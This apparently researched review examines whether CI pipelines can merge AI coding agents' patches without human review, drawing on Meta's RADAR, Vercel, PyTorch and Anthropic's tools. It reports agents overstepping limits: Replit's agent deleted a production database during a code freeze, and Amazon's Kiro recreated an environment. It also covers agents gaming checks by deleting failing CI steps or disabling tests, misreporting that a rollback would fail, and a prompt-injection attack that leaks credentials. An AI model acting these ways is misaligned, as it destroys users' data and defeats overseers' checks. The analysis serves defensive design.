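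Xia and Miller found more rework in projects that skip review. For each 10-point rise in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, the rate at which later commits changed agents' lines, relative to human lines, rose by about 6%. The link may not be causal, since projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. The six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

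### When agents edit the pipeline

In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 99,930 runs of GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, from 31,048 agent pull requests. Runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed the CI configuration and 74.87% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.138). Runs for Copilot, Cursor and Devin pull requests succeeded significantly more often when the configuration changed. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

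That conclusion is too strong for a team deciding whether to merge such changes unread. The study has no human comparison group, and about a quarter of runs failed either way. More fundamentally, a pull request that edits a workflow file can change the checks it has to pass, which Soualhi and Suleiman call a circular verification failure. A build that passes because the agent deleted the failing step counts as a success in Ghaleb's figures. The agent could get the same result less visibly by letting the step fail without stopping the build, or by running fewer tests.

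A successful build also doesn't rule out faults that appear only later. Many pipelines deploy code only after a merge, so the pull request's build never runs the deployment steps. A build can also succeed when the workflow has unnecessary permissions or prints a password in the log.

A team can get a more independent result by running the old workflow on the patched code, which would expose a patch that passes only because it removed a check. This can't validate a real repair to the workflow, because the old version is the broken one, so a person still has to read that kind of change. The need for human review is a practical reason to withhold control-plane authority from an agent.

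Maintainers treat these changes inconsistently. In AIDev, agents' pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, while similar ones that changed only application code took 3.5 hours. Changes to CI files were linked to the longest delays. Yet 43.1% of the mixed pull requests merged silently, half of them within about 26 minutes. In MOSAIC-3M, 56.2% merged silently, though that figure comes from only 80 pull requests.

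### Three incidents

A destructive command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it, whereas a bad patch must pass the pipeline's gates before it can do harm. The first two incidents below involve commands and permissions. The role of AI in the third is largely disputed.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent, which had access to a live database. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. It still deleted the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

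The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with no technical control to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible. Replit introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true.

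In December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, whose account GeekWire summarises, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that it had the permissions of the engineer using it and could proceed without approval.

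Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It received no customer enquiries about the outage. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which The Decoder considers hard to reconcile with simple user error. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon denies that it affected the cloud division, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

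The dispute over blame matters less to a team setting up a pipeline, because the permissions were too broad in both versions of events. An agent with its own restricted account can't inherit broader permissions from the senior engineer who starts it.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents until someone deleted the reference.

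Amazon says the outages were unrelated and none involved AI-written code. It says one involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems let that error spread further than it should have, and that it has since updated its internal guidance. Readers can't tell from the public evidence whether the deleted reference was accurate. If Amazon is right, reviewing agents' patches before merging them would not have prevented the failure, because a person made the mistake. Limiting how far one change could spread might have reduced the damage.

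### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

None of the three company incidents clearly involved a pipeline merging an agent's bad patch that no one had read. This is little evidence that such merges are rare, because they would be harder to recognise than a deleted database. If a patch made a shop charge the wrong amount for delivery, the error would look like any other bug, and the shop might never trace it to an agent.

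Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. The Replit case became public because Lemkin posted about it, and the Amazon cases because people inside the company talked to a newspaper or an internal document reached one. News coverage can also overrepresent AI failures, since an outage with a possible link to AI makes a better story than an ordinary one.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of harmless merges as well as a complete list of incidents. Ten bad patches in a year would be a 10% failure rate for a firm that merged 100 agent patches, but 0.01% for one that merged 100,000. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That figure counts organisations, so a firm with one outage in several years of heavy use counts the same as a firm with one every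 week.

### Hostile text

An attacker may be able to cause similar damage on purpose by planting instructions in text that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its working material together as text, and it can't always identify which parts come from someone with authority over it. It may therefore follow instructions in a document it was only supposed to read.

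A CI agent can encounter text written by many strangers. Anyone can open an issue on most public projects, build logs contain whatever the tests and installed packages print, and dependencies include their own documentation and code comments.

Suppose an attacker gains control of a small package that a project uses and makes it print an error message during installation. The attacker words the message as advice on fixing the build, including an instruction to put the system's settings in the pull request's description. If those settings include the password for publishing new releases, an agent that follows the advice will leak the password when it opens the pull request, so reviewing the patch before the merge would be too late.

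CI pipelines were open to attack before they had agents. In poisoned pipeline execution, an outsider submits a change to the pipeline's instructions that makes the CI server run the outsider's code. Projects can defend against this by restricting who may change or run workflows. An agent with permission to edit workflow files weakens that defence, because an outsider who lacks it can try to get the agent to make the change.

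### Limiting the damage

Filters and warnings in the prompt may stop some of these attacks, but a team can't count on a model to ignore all hostile text. It is safer to assume that the agent will sometimes obey such text and to limit what it can do. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving each part of the system only the permissions it needs.

The shop could divide the work into separate jobs. The agent's job can read the code and the log and edit its own copy, but it has no passwords and can connect only to the package server and the model. It outputs only a patch. A script with no language model in it then checks which files the patch changes and opens the pull request, using a credential that allows nothing else. A third job, which runs only merged code, holds the deployment password. The agent therefore can't leak that password or reach the production database to delete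 it.

The test job needs the same treatment as the agent's job. It runs code the agent wrote, so the patch can access any password available to the tests.

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects turn off automatic merging and require approval from a person other than the author whenever a pull request touches a sensitive directory, such as the one that holds GitHub workflows. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists who must approve changes to each path. That file needs protection as well, or an agent could remove the approval rule and then change the files it covered.

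Path rules can miss indirect changes. A workflow often calls a script stored elsewhere in the project, so an agent can change what a step does without touching the workflow file. The protected list should include the scripts and build settings that the pipeline uses, even though a person will then have to review more patches.

These controls don't prevent hostile text from influencing an ordinary patch. A planted comment might lead the agent to remove a permission check from the shop's code, and the patch would pass if no test covered that check. A team can reduce the risk by having a reviewer check any patch written after the agent has read an issue or comment from outside the team. It can't apply that rule to every log, because most logs contain output from other people's packages. Pinning dependencies to versions the team has already checked would at least stop a newly compromised release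 from reaching the agent unnoticed.

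## How do organisations already merge patches without a human reviewer?

GitHub's public history contains almost no evidence about pipelines that merge patches automatically, so the best evidence comes from companies that run them. Meta has published the most detailed account, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges some of the company's code changes without a human reviewer.

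Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the amount of code in each human-merged change grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

### How RADAR chooses what to merge

RADAR first identifies whether a person or a program wrote the change and, if a program, what kind. The answer determines which checks follow.

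| Source of the change | Check on the source | Check on each change |
|---|---|---|
| Program that follows a fixed rule | Engineers approve the rule once | No risk score or AI review |
| Program that uses a language model to make bulk edits | Engineers review its configuration | Risk score and AI review |
| Agent that follows a task recipe | 60-day record, daily cap and blocklist | Risk score and AI review |
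| Person | Job, experience and on-call duty | Stricter risk score and AI review |

A program that renames a function by a fixed rule always edits the same code in the same way, so engineers can check the rule instead of each edit. A language model may edit the same code differently each time, so RADAR checks each of the model's changes individually.

The agent with a task recipe is the closest to the shop's patching agent. Meta's agent, RACER, works from recipes called runbooks, which are prepared prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code, fixing linter warnings or repairing broken tests. If the shop had a runbook for linter warnings and used Meta's rules, a patch would go through these steps:

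1. **Record.** Over the past 60 days, the runbook's patches must have caused no production incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. The runbook also needs a minimum number of merged patches.
2. **Daily cap.** RADAR limits how many of the runbook's patches can merge in a day. The caps range from 10 to 2,000.
3. **Exclusions.** Patches to open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting rules and code that needs extra reviews go to a person. RADAR also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.
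4. **Risk score.** The Diff Risk Score, Meta's prediction of which changes will cause incidents, must place the patch among the safest 50% of changes if the runbook is on a trusted list, or the safest 20% if it isn't.
5. **AI review.** A language model reads the patch and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. It can accept the patch only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security flaw, sends the patch to a person.
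6. **Delay.** An approved patch waits for a set time before it merges, and anyone can reject it during the wait.

These rules may be less strict in practice, because each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its risk-score threshold so far that it in effect relies on the AI reviewer alone for automated changes. The delay protects the codebase only if somebody looks at the waiting patches, and Adams and colleagues don't report how long it lasts or how often anyone objects.

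The list of safe edits includes "defensive programming additions", such as a check that a value exists before the program uses it. Many of the wrong patches in PatchBench added this kind of check where the program crashed, so an AI reviewer that treats such checks as safe could approve a patch that hides a fault.

RADAR has stricter controls for tests. It blocks runbooks whose names contain certain keywords, including "test", so that agents don't change the test infrastructure unsupervised. This is consistent with the argument for treating tests as gates, although a filter on names would miss a runbook called "fix failing checks".

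Changes that people write follow a separate path. By default, authors can merge only the safest 5% immediately and have a colleague review them afterwards. If one of these changes also passes a stricter set of checks, nobody else needs to review it. The author has normally read the change, so this is a smaller step than merging an agent's patch unread.

### Reverts and incidents at Meta

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%) when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Chance is not a plausible explanation for these differences, given the number of changes.

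Selection is a much better explanation for the gap. RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The Diff Risk Score alone could account for a large part of the gap. In Meta's own example, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% have an incident rate about one-thirteenth that of the risky group, even if people review both groups the same way.

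A fairer test would take changes that passed all of RADAR's checks, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the two halves. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random. They also note that Meta kept altering the eligibility rules during the rollout, which may have shifted the mix of changes.

The results also combine fixed-rule edits, agents' patches and changes that people wrote. Suppose a tenth of the changes were agents' patches, and developers reverted those as often as ordinary changes but reverted the rest only about a quarter as often. The overall revert rate would still be one-third of normal. The published figures therefore give no failure rate for unattended patching by agents.

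The choice of denominator may also make RADAR's revert and incident rates look too low. Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not merge. Changes that never merged could not have caused an incident or needed a revert. If none of the 203,570 ever merged, excluding them would raise the revert rate from one-third to just over half of the normal rate, and the incident rate from one-fiftieth to about one thirty-first. The true correction is probably smaller, because people will have merged some of these changes after reviewing them. Meta also publishes only ratios, so another company can't work out how many reverts or incidents to expect per 1,000 patches.

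During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues report that safety did not get worse. They don't give separate revert or incident rates for before and after the switch, so readers can't check that claim.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring it to zero. DX, a company that studies developer productivity, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of roughly 70%. The median time in review fell by 35%. Both figures compare against changes that people reviewed, which were probably harder on average.

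Adams and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, or revert a harmless change as a precaution, and when several changes merge close together it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. Meta also has unusually thorough automated testing and staged releases. The researchers did not measure how much value the replaced reviews would have added. A footnote says experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, but it doesn't explain how they decided.

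RADAR shows that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes without human review and with no visible rise in incidents. It is weaker evidence that human reviewers would have found no problems in those changes.

### A clean record instead of repeated runs

RADAR assesses a runbook by its record and each patch by its content. It does not run the agent several times on the same task to see whether the results agree. This is mostly sensible for deciding what to merge, because agreement between runs doesn't make the next patch more likely to be right. A team needs to know how often patches that pass every check turn out to be bad, and a record across hundreds of different files comes closer to showing that than repeated runs would.

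But if Meta updates the model behind RACER on day 50, most of the 60-day record will come from the old model. None of the published criteria requires the record to restart after a model update.

Once a runbook qualifies for automatic merging, one criterion, how often human reviewers reject its patches, also becomes less informative. Few people read patches that merge automatically, so rejections become rare whether or not the patches are good. Reverts and incidents still count, but they don't capture faults that go unnoticed, such as the shop's wrong delivery charge.

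Run-to-run variation matters more in the AI reviewer. A patch that scores 7 out of 10 on one run might score 8 on the next, and an agent that resubmits rejected work would eventually get some bad patches through by luck. *Policy-based auto-approval*, a guide from the consultancy VirtusLab, requires the classifier to put the same change in the same risk class on every run. A team could test its own reviewer by submitting 100 old patches five times each and counting how many it approves on some runs but not others. A reviewer could pass this test and still put a dangerous patch in the wrong class every time.

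### Vercel's low-risk pull requests

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a simpler system for a codebase that includes the web-hosting company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. Google's Gemini model reads the title, description and edits of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high risk and need a human reviewer. An agent approves low-risk changes, which include styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off. Whatever the label, a person must review any pull request that changes 100 or more files or touches a protected path.

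The model has to quote evidence from the code before it labels a change, so a harmless title shouldn't disguise a risky edit. If it finds no evidence of risk, it chooses "low". This works well for a change of colour but less well for an edit that could break code elsewhere, such as a small change to a function that the payment code also uses. The label also estimates only how much harm a change could do, not whether the change is correct.

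Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled pull requests without affecting anything, while the team spent about three weeks improving its prompt. In the second, the model posted its reasons so that engineers could challenge them. In the third, its approvals replaced human ones. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if the revert rate or the number of rollbacks exceeded three times its normal level, or if the team turned against the idea.

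| Low-risk pull requests | Merged | Later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped human review | 671 | 0 |
| Received human review | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |

This comparison is better than Meta's because both groups passed the same filter, but pull requests were not assigned to the groups at random. Authors could ask for a review, and they probably did so more often when they were unsure of a change. The two reverts could easily have fallen in the same group by chance. Vercel also does not separate pull requests written by people from those written by agents, so a person had probably already read many of the 671 carefully.

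The 58% in the title must come from a different period or a different count. In the experiment, 43% of low-risk pull requests were still reviewed, so even if every pull request had been low risk, only 57% could have skipped review.

Vercel argues that mandatory review was not working, because 52% of approvals came with no comment and 18% of pull requests got an approval within five minutes. But an approval without comments may also mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong. Authors may also take more care when they know a colleague will read their work, which Adams and colleagues list among the benefits of review at Meta. This is a weaker reason to keep reviewing agents' patches, since an agent has no reputation among colleagues to protect.

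The effect on riskier changes may be the most useful result. Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Human review still missed one important fault during the experiment, when a person approved a change to the site's redirects that the model had labelled high risk, and the change caused an incident.

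Because the model reads text that an attacker might write, Vercel gives it no tools and lets it choose only between two labels. Vercel also never automatically approves pull requests from first-time contributors. An attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled as low risk, and the protected paths would stop it only if they covered the changed code. Vercel's description of the worst outcome of an attack, the approval of one low-risk pull request, therefore seems too optimistic.

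Other companies also let AI approve pull requests. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, the marketing-software company Customer.io reports that pull requests with AI approval merged faster, and describes a serious compliance problem that the system passed to a person. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites figures from Intercom, where AI approves more than 19% of pull requests. In Intercom's backend code, 0.53% of AI-written changes were later reverted, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Those rates compare who wrote the code rather than who approved it, and people may have kept the harder work for themselves. Intercom also points out that a person had approved every change behind its past outages, but this proves little if people had approved nearly all of its changes.

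### PyTorch and the question of whose patches to trust

The machine-learning project PyTorch adopted a narrower version of Meta's approach in November 2026. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), GreenLight is an open-source tool modelled on RADAR that can approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

PyTorch (2026) had set out the plan in a playbook in May. Automatic approval would apply only to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files, and was meant to speed up easy reviews without lowering the standard for merging. The playbook describes Meta's internal results as good but gives no figures. For ordinary contributions, a person must still read every line that an AI writes, so GreenLight removes only the second human reader.

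PyTorch did not accept unreviewed AI code in its main repository at the time. It kept experiments with such code in separate repositories, where a named person remained responsible for the code and reviewed its overall design. The code also had to sit behind an interface designed by a person, so that the team could discard and rewrite it. As the one exception in its playbook, PyTorch would consider merging unreviewed code if a person had reviewed a separate program that checks the code's output. This would suit a sorting routine, where a short program can confirm that the result is in order, better than a delivery rule whose right answer depends on what the shop intended.

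PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a related tool that comes closer to CI repair. It takes a pull request that a person has approved and gets it ready to merge. If CI fails, Claude either writes one commit to fix the failure or, if the failure looks spurious, changes nothing. The model is meant to touch only code that a person has already read, which limits the risk from hostile text in a stranger's patch. The tool treats its own commits as trusted, so the repair doesn't need new approval. A person asks for the merge at the start and is meant to leave the pull request alone until the tool has finished.

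The experience of other open-source projects helps explain the restriction to trusted authors. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, a database project, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Opening a pull request used to take enough effort to show that the author cared about the project, but an agent can now produce one from a short prompt.

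Lamb still sees many AI-written changes that solve the wrong problem or treat a symptom, and knows of no valuable production system that agents have "built, reviewed, and maintained without substantial human review". This is compatible with the results from Meta and Vercel, because people at both companies still review the riskier changes, and the agents work for known employees on chosen tasks.

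### Anthropic's Claude Ship

Anthropic said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its AI reviewer would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call", but by November 2026 it was selling a tool that could approve them. Smith (2026) had reported in September, in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, that GitHub had taken the same step with Copilot.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three parts of Claude Ship. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward repairs failing CI checks, resolves merge conflicts and responds to reviewers' comments. After each change, it posts what it did and how to undo it. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can approve routine changes if a policy file in the team's codebase allows it. Separating repair from approval prevents the agent that writes a fix from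 also approving it, although both parts use Claude models and may miss the same errors.

The policy file controls how much human review remains, so it needs the same protection as a workflow file. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, a team can set how many people must approve each kind of change, name who reviews sensitive code and choose whether the author counts as an approver. The team can begin in observe mode, in which the tool posts its decisions but approves nothing, and compare those decisions with its reviewers' own.

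The published outcomes come from Anthropic's own Claude Code team. The team uses a classifier to decide whether each pull request needs approval from nobody, one person or two people (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Changes to some paths always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents. New features reach Anthropic's employees before customers, and engineers can switch them off quickly.

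From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more pull requests (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Users notice the total number of faults, so a team that merges much more code needs a lower failure rate to keep the product as reliable as before.

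These figures don't isolate the effect of removing reviewers, because they cover every merged pull request, including those that people reviewed. Models and tests may also have improved over the same months. Wang doesn't report what share merged with no human approval. Anthropic sells the product that the results promote, so figures from a few independent customers would be more convincing. One early customer, the telecoms company TELUS, says it still keeps a person in the loop.

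### Spotify keeps the reviewer

Spotify uses agents for routine changes across thousands of software components, but its engineers still review the pull requests. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranks agent failures by seriousness. Producing no pull request is a minor annoyance, and producing one that fails CI wastes an engineer's time. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but does the wrong thing, because reviewers struggle to spot such errors across so many components.

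Spotify's agent can edit files and run a set of checks, but separate software pushes the code and opens the pull request. The checks format, build and test the code, and the pull request doesn't open if any of them fails. A second model then compares the patch with the original instructions. Spotify added this step because some agents went beyond their instructions, for example by refactoring code or disabling flaky tests.

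The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects itself in about half of those, so around one session in eight ends in a rejection instead of a pull request for an engineer to read. Spotify had not yet evaluated how often the judge's decisions are correct. Such a judge should be good at noticing unrequested edits, but it would be less likely to catch the shop's `items < 20` patch, which changes only the line in question and looks like an attempt to follow the instructions.

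Spotify does not publish how many patches pass every check but are still wrong. Without that figure, keeping the reviewer is the cautious choice, though Spotify says reviewers find these faults hard to see.

### Rules that keep a person involved

Regulation can also be a reason to keep a reviewer. RADAR excludes code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law. Section 404 of the Act requires a public company's managers to report every year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

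Although the Act doesn't mention code review, many companies require a second person to approve changes to the software that produces their accounts, because they can't vouch for the accounts if one programmer can quietly change that software. A company that removes this reviewer has to put another control in place and satisfy its auditor that it works, so it is much simpler to exclude this code from automatic merging.

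The principle behind the second approver is separation of duties, which is control AC-5 in NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An organisation applying this control identifies duties that different people should perform and sets access rights to match, to prevent one person from misusing their access without an accomplice.

Agents can weaken this separation of duties without anyone noticing. If a developer writes both the patching agent's prompt and the AI reviewer's policy, the log shows one agent writing each patch and another approving it, but one person controls both. The same problem arises if the developer is the only human approver. To keep the duties separate, someone else should control the reviewer's instructions and the approval policy.

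Some standards explicitly allow automated review. Version 4.0 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard requires companies to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release, either by hand, automatically or both. Someone other than the author must do any manual review, and management must approve the result. A company that handles card payments could therefore meet this requirement with automated review, but it must still follow the standard's other rules on testing and approving changes.

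Vercel makes a similar argument about SOC 2, a framework that auditors use to report on a service company's controls. It says compliance requires a consistent process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving changes, not a manual review of each one. SOC 2's criterion for managing changes does list those activities without specifying who or what must review the code. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system, and the company reports that it stayed compliant throughout.

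Vercel also thinks its records have improved, because each pull request now comes with a written risk assessment, whereas half of the old approvals had no explanation. These assessments will help an auditor only if they are accurate, and a model can write a plausible reason for a wrong label. Another company's auditor might also disagree, so a team should ask its own auditor before it removes a reviewer from code that an audit covers.

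### Who will understand the code?

Reviewers learn from the code they read. In a Microsoft study that DX describes, only 14% of review comments concerned defects, although most developers gave finding defects as a main reason for review. More than half also used reviews to explore other solutions, and many valued them for sharing knowledge and keeping up with colleagues' work. DX warns that a team that skips reviews of low-risk changes could gradually lose the ability to explain its own software, and might not notice until an outage.

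Adams and colleagues accept that automatic approval trades some of this learning for speed. They consider the trade favourable for now because the changes RADAR reviews differ in kind from those people usually review. That is plausible for removing unused code, since few people would learn much from reading it. They attribute the conclusion to a network analysis, but their paper gives neither its method nor its results. They add that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes.

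Vercel engineers can still choose to review low-risk changes, and some teams do so to share knowledge. But 70% of these voluntary reviews contained no comments, so only about 13% of all low-risk pull requests led to a written discussion. Reviewers can still learn by reading the code, but authors learn nothing from an approval without comments.

Wang says review serves to build shared understanding as well as to find faults, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Anthropic team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase. That is true of most large codebases, and the greater danger is that no one understands a particular part when it breaks.

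That danger is greater for agents' patches than for human ones, because a developer whose change merges without review at least understands it, while nobody understands an agent's patch that merges unread. Merging agents' patches unread could also make it harder to find reviewers for the remaining changes. Chen and Stratton found that most reviewers already know the code they review, and fewer people will know it if agents both write and approve most of the changes.

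PyTorch's playbook offers a partial remedy by giving each part of the codebase an owner who understands the overall design and can comment before a change merges. It also suggests that owners can understand code they haven't read fairly well by asking an AI factual questions about it. This may be enough to guide the design, but the owner would be relying on a model's description of code that a model wrote. Reading a random sample of merged patches would let the owner check those answers, and might uncover faults that never led to a revert.

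## How much evidence justifies removing the reviewer?

Removing the reviewer saves time and money on every patch, but now and then it lets through a harmful patch that the reviewer would have stopped. Review is worth keeping when:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*

- *p* is the chance that a patch is harmful even though it passed every automatic check.
- *c* is the share of those harmful patches that a reviewer would catch.
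- *L* is the average loss when a harmful patch escapes.
- *R* is the cost of reviewing one patch, including the delay.

Suppose the shop's agent writes both documentation fixes and changes to the payment code. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Documentation fix | Payments change |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1% | 1% |
| *c* | 50% | 50% |
| *L* | $200 | $50,000 |
| *R* | $30 | $60 |
| Average saving from review (*p* × *c* × *L*) | $1 | $250 |
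| Break-even value of *p* × *c* (*R* / *L*) | 15% | 0.12% |

Reviewing a documentation fix costs $30 and saves $1, while reviewing a payments change costs $60 and saves $250. The agent makes mistakes equally often in both, so the difference comes almost entirely from how much harm a mistake does. The last row gives the target for a trial. The shop can stop reviewing payments changes once reviewers would catch a harmful fault in fewer than about one patch in 830.

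*R* includes delay as well as the reviewer's wages. Kraishan found that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. That wait hardly matters for a documentation fix, but it may hold up a whole team when the build is broken. Agents' patches may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The value of whatever reviewers learn about the codebase should be subtracted from *R*.

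The inequality uses an average loss, so it is a poor guide where one fault could ruin the firm. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No trial of a patching agent could demonstrate an error rate anything close to that low. A firm with comparable stakes needs to limit what a patch can do, however good the agent's record is.

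### What human reviewers catch

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. They used different methods to collect bugs that people had found before the merge and bugs that people had found afterwards, then took 500 from each group. The sample therefore gives at best a rough estimate of 50% for *c*, because the equal split was the researchers' choice and every bug that nobody has found is left out.

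The same benchmark shows how much human review adds to AI review. In its five most serious comments, Claude Opus 5, the best AI reviewer tested, identified 71.9% of the bugs. People and Opus 5 together found 82.1%, so *c*, the share of the bugs missed by Opus 5 that people caught, is about 36%. The AI reviewer also lowers *p*. If the payments example had no AI reviewer, adding one as good as Opus 5 would cut the value of human review from $250 to $51 a patch, slightly less than the human review costs.

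A real payments team should not rely on that result. Opus 5 left about six comments on each pull request, so a pipeline that blocked every patch that received a comment might block nearly everything. If only the most serious comment counted, Opus 5 would have caught 42% of the bugs. The AI reviewers also did worse on pull requests that fix bugs, which are most of what a CI agent writes. Their detection rates fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on two large private codebases.

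People and AI reviewers tend to miss different things. Yang and colleagues found that people were relatively good at catching maintainability problems but relatively poor at catching severe bugs. Since severe bugs account for most of *L*, a reviewer who catches half of all faults may prevent much less than half of the losses.

Security faults are a clear example. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 volunteers, most of them professional engineers, to review a code change and assume that the tests passed. The change contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote sensitive data to a log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm.

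| Instructions | Found the leak to the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |

Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when it covered only problems relevant to the change. Some reviewers who missed the faults were focused on readability or structure, and others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), had a similar result. Many developers found a vulnerability only after they were warned that it was there. The volunteers were reviewing a stranger's code with nothing at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply to a payments team. But the size of the effect suggests that *c* depends heavily on what a team asks its reviewers to do.

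Reviewers also disagree about whether a patch is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 machine-written patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 62.4% of the patches.

Reviewers' judgement can also depend on who they think wrote the code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four vulnerabilities. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the patches. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that its origin was the reason. Participants also preferred patches that made clear how they fixed the problem. That could favour agents,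 because a language model can write a clear explanation of a bad patch.

Many agent pull requests may never get a human review. Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 61% had no recorded review, and AI tools alone had reviewed most of the others. People took part in reviewing only 16%, though this is a lower bound because some people will have read the code without commenting. Many of their comments were also instructions rather than assessments of the code. Within the same projects, 34% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent or to CI, compared with 6% on pull requests written by people.

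*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code becomes a rubber stamp, because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful reading takes too much effort. If so, *c* is close to zero and review is a waste of money. But a low *c* means that harmful patches are already getting through, and removing the reviewer won't stop them. If a reviewer who skims catches 5% of harmful payments changes, review saves $25 a patch, which is less than its $60 cost. If a reviewer who knows what to look for catches 60%, it saves $300. For payments, the sensible choice is between a careful review and none.

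### How many clean patches are enough?

Public data give only a rough idea of *p*. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' and people's pull requests mostly did not differ significantly in how often they introduced bugs, and that the agents' rate fell over time. But people had chosen to merge those patches, and the shop needs data on the patches its own pipeline would have merged.

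The shop can estimate *p* × *c* without measuring *p* and *c* separately. It would keep its reviewers for a trial period and record the share of patches in which they find a harmful fault after every automatic check has passed. This share leaves out harmful patches that the reviewers miss, but those would get through with or without review. The estimate depends on the reviewers working as carefully as they would if the decision were theirs alone.

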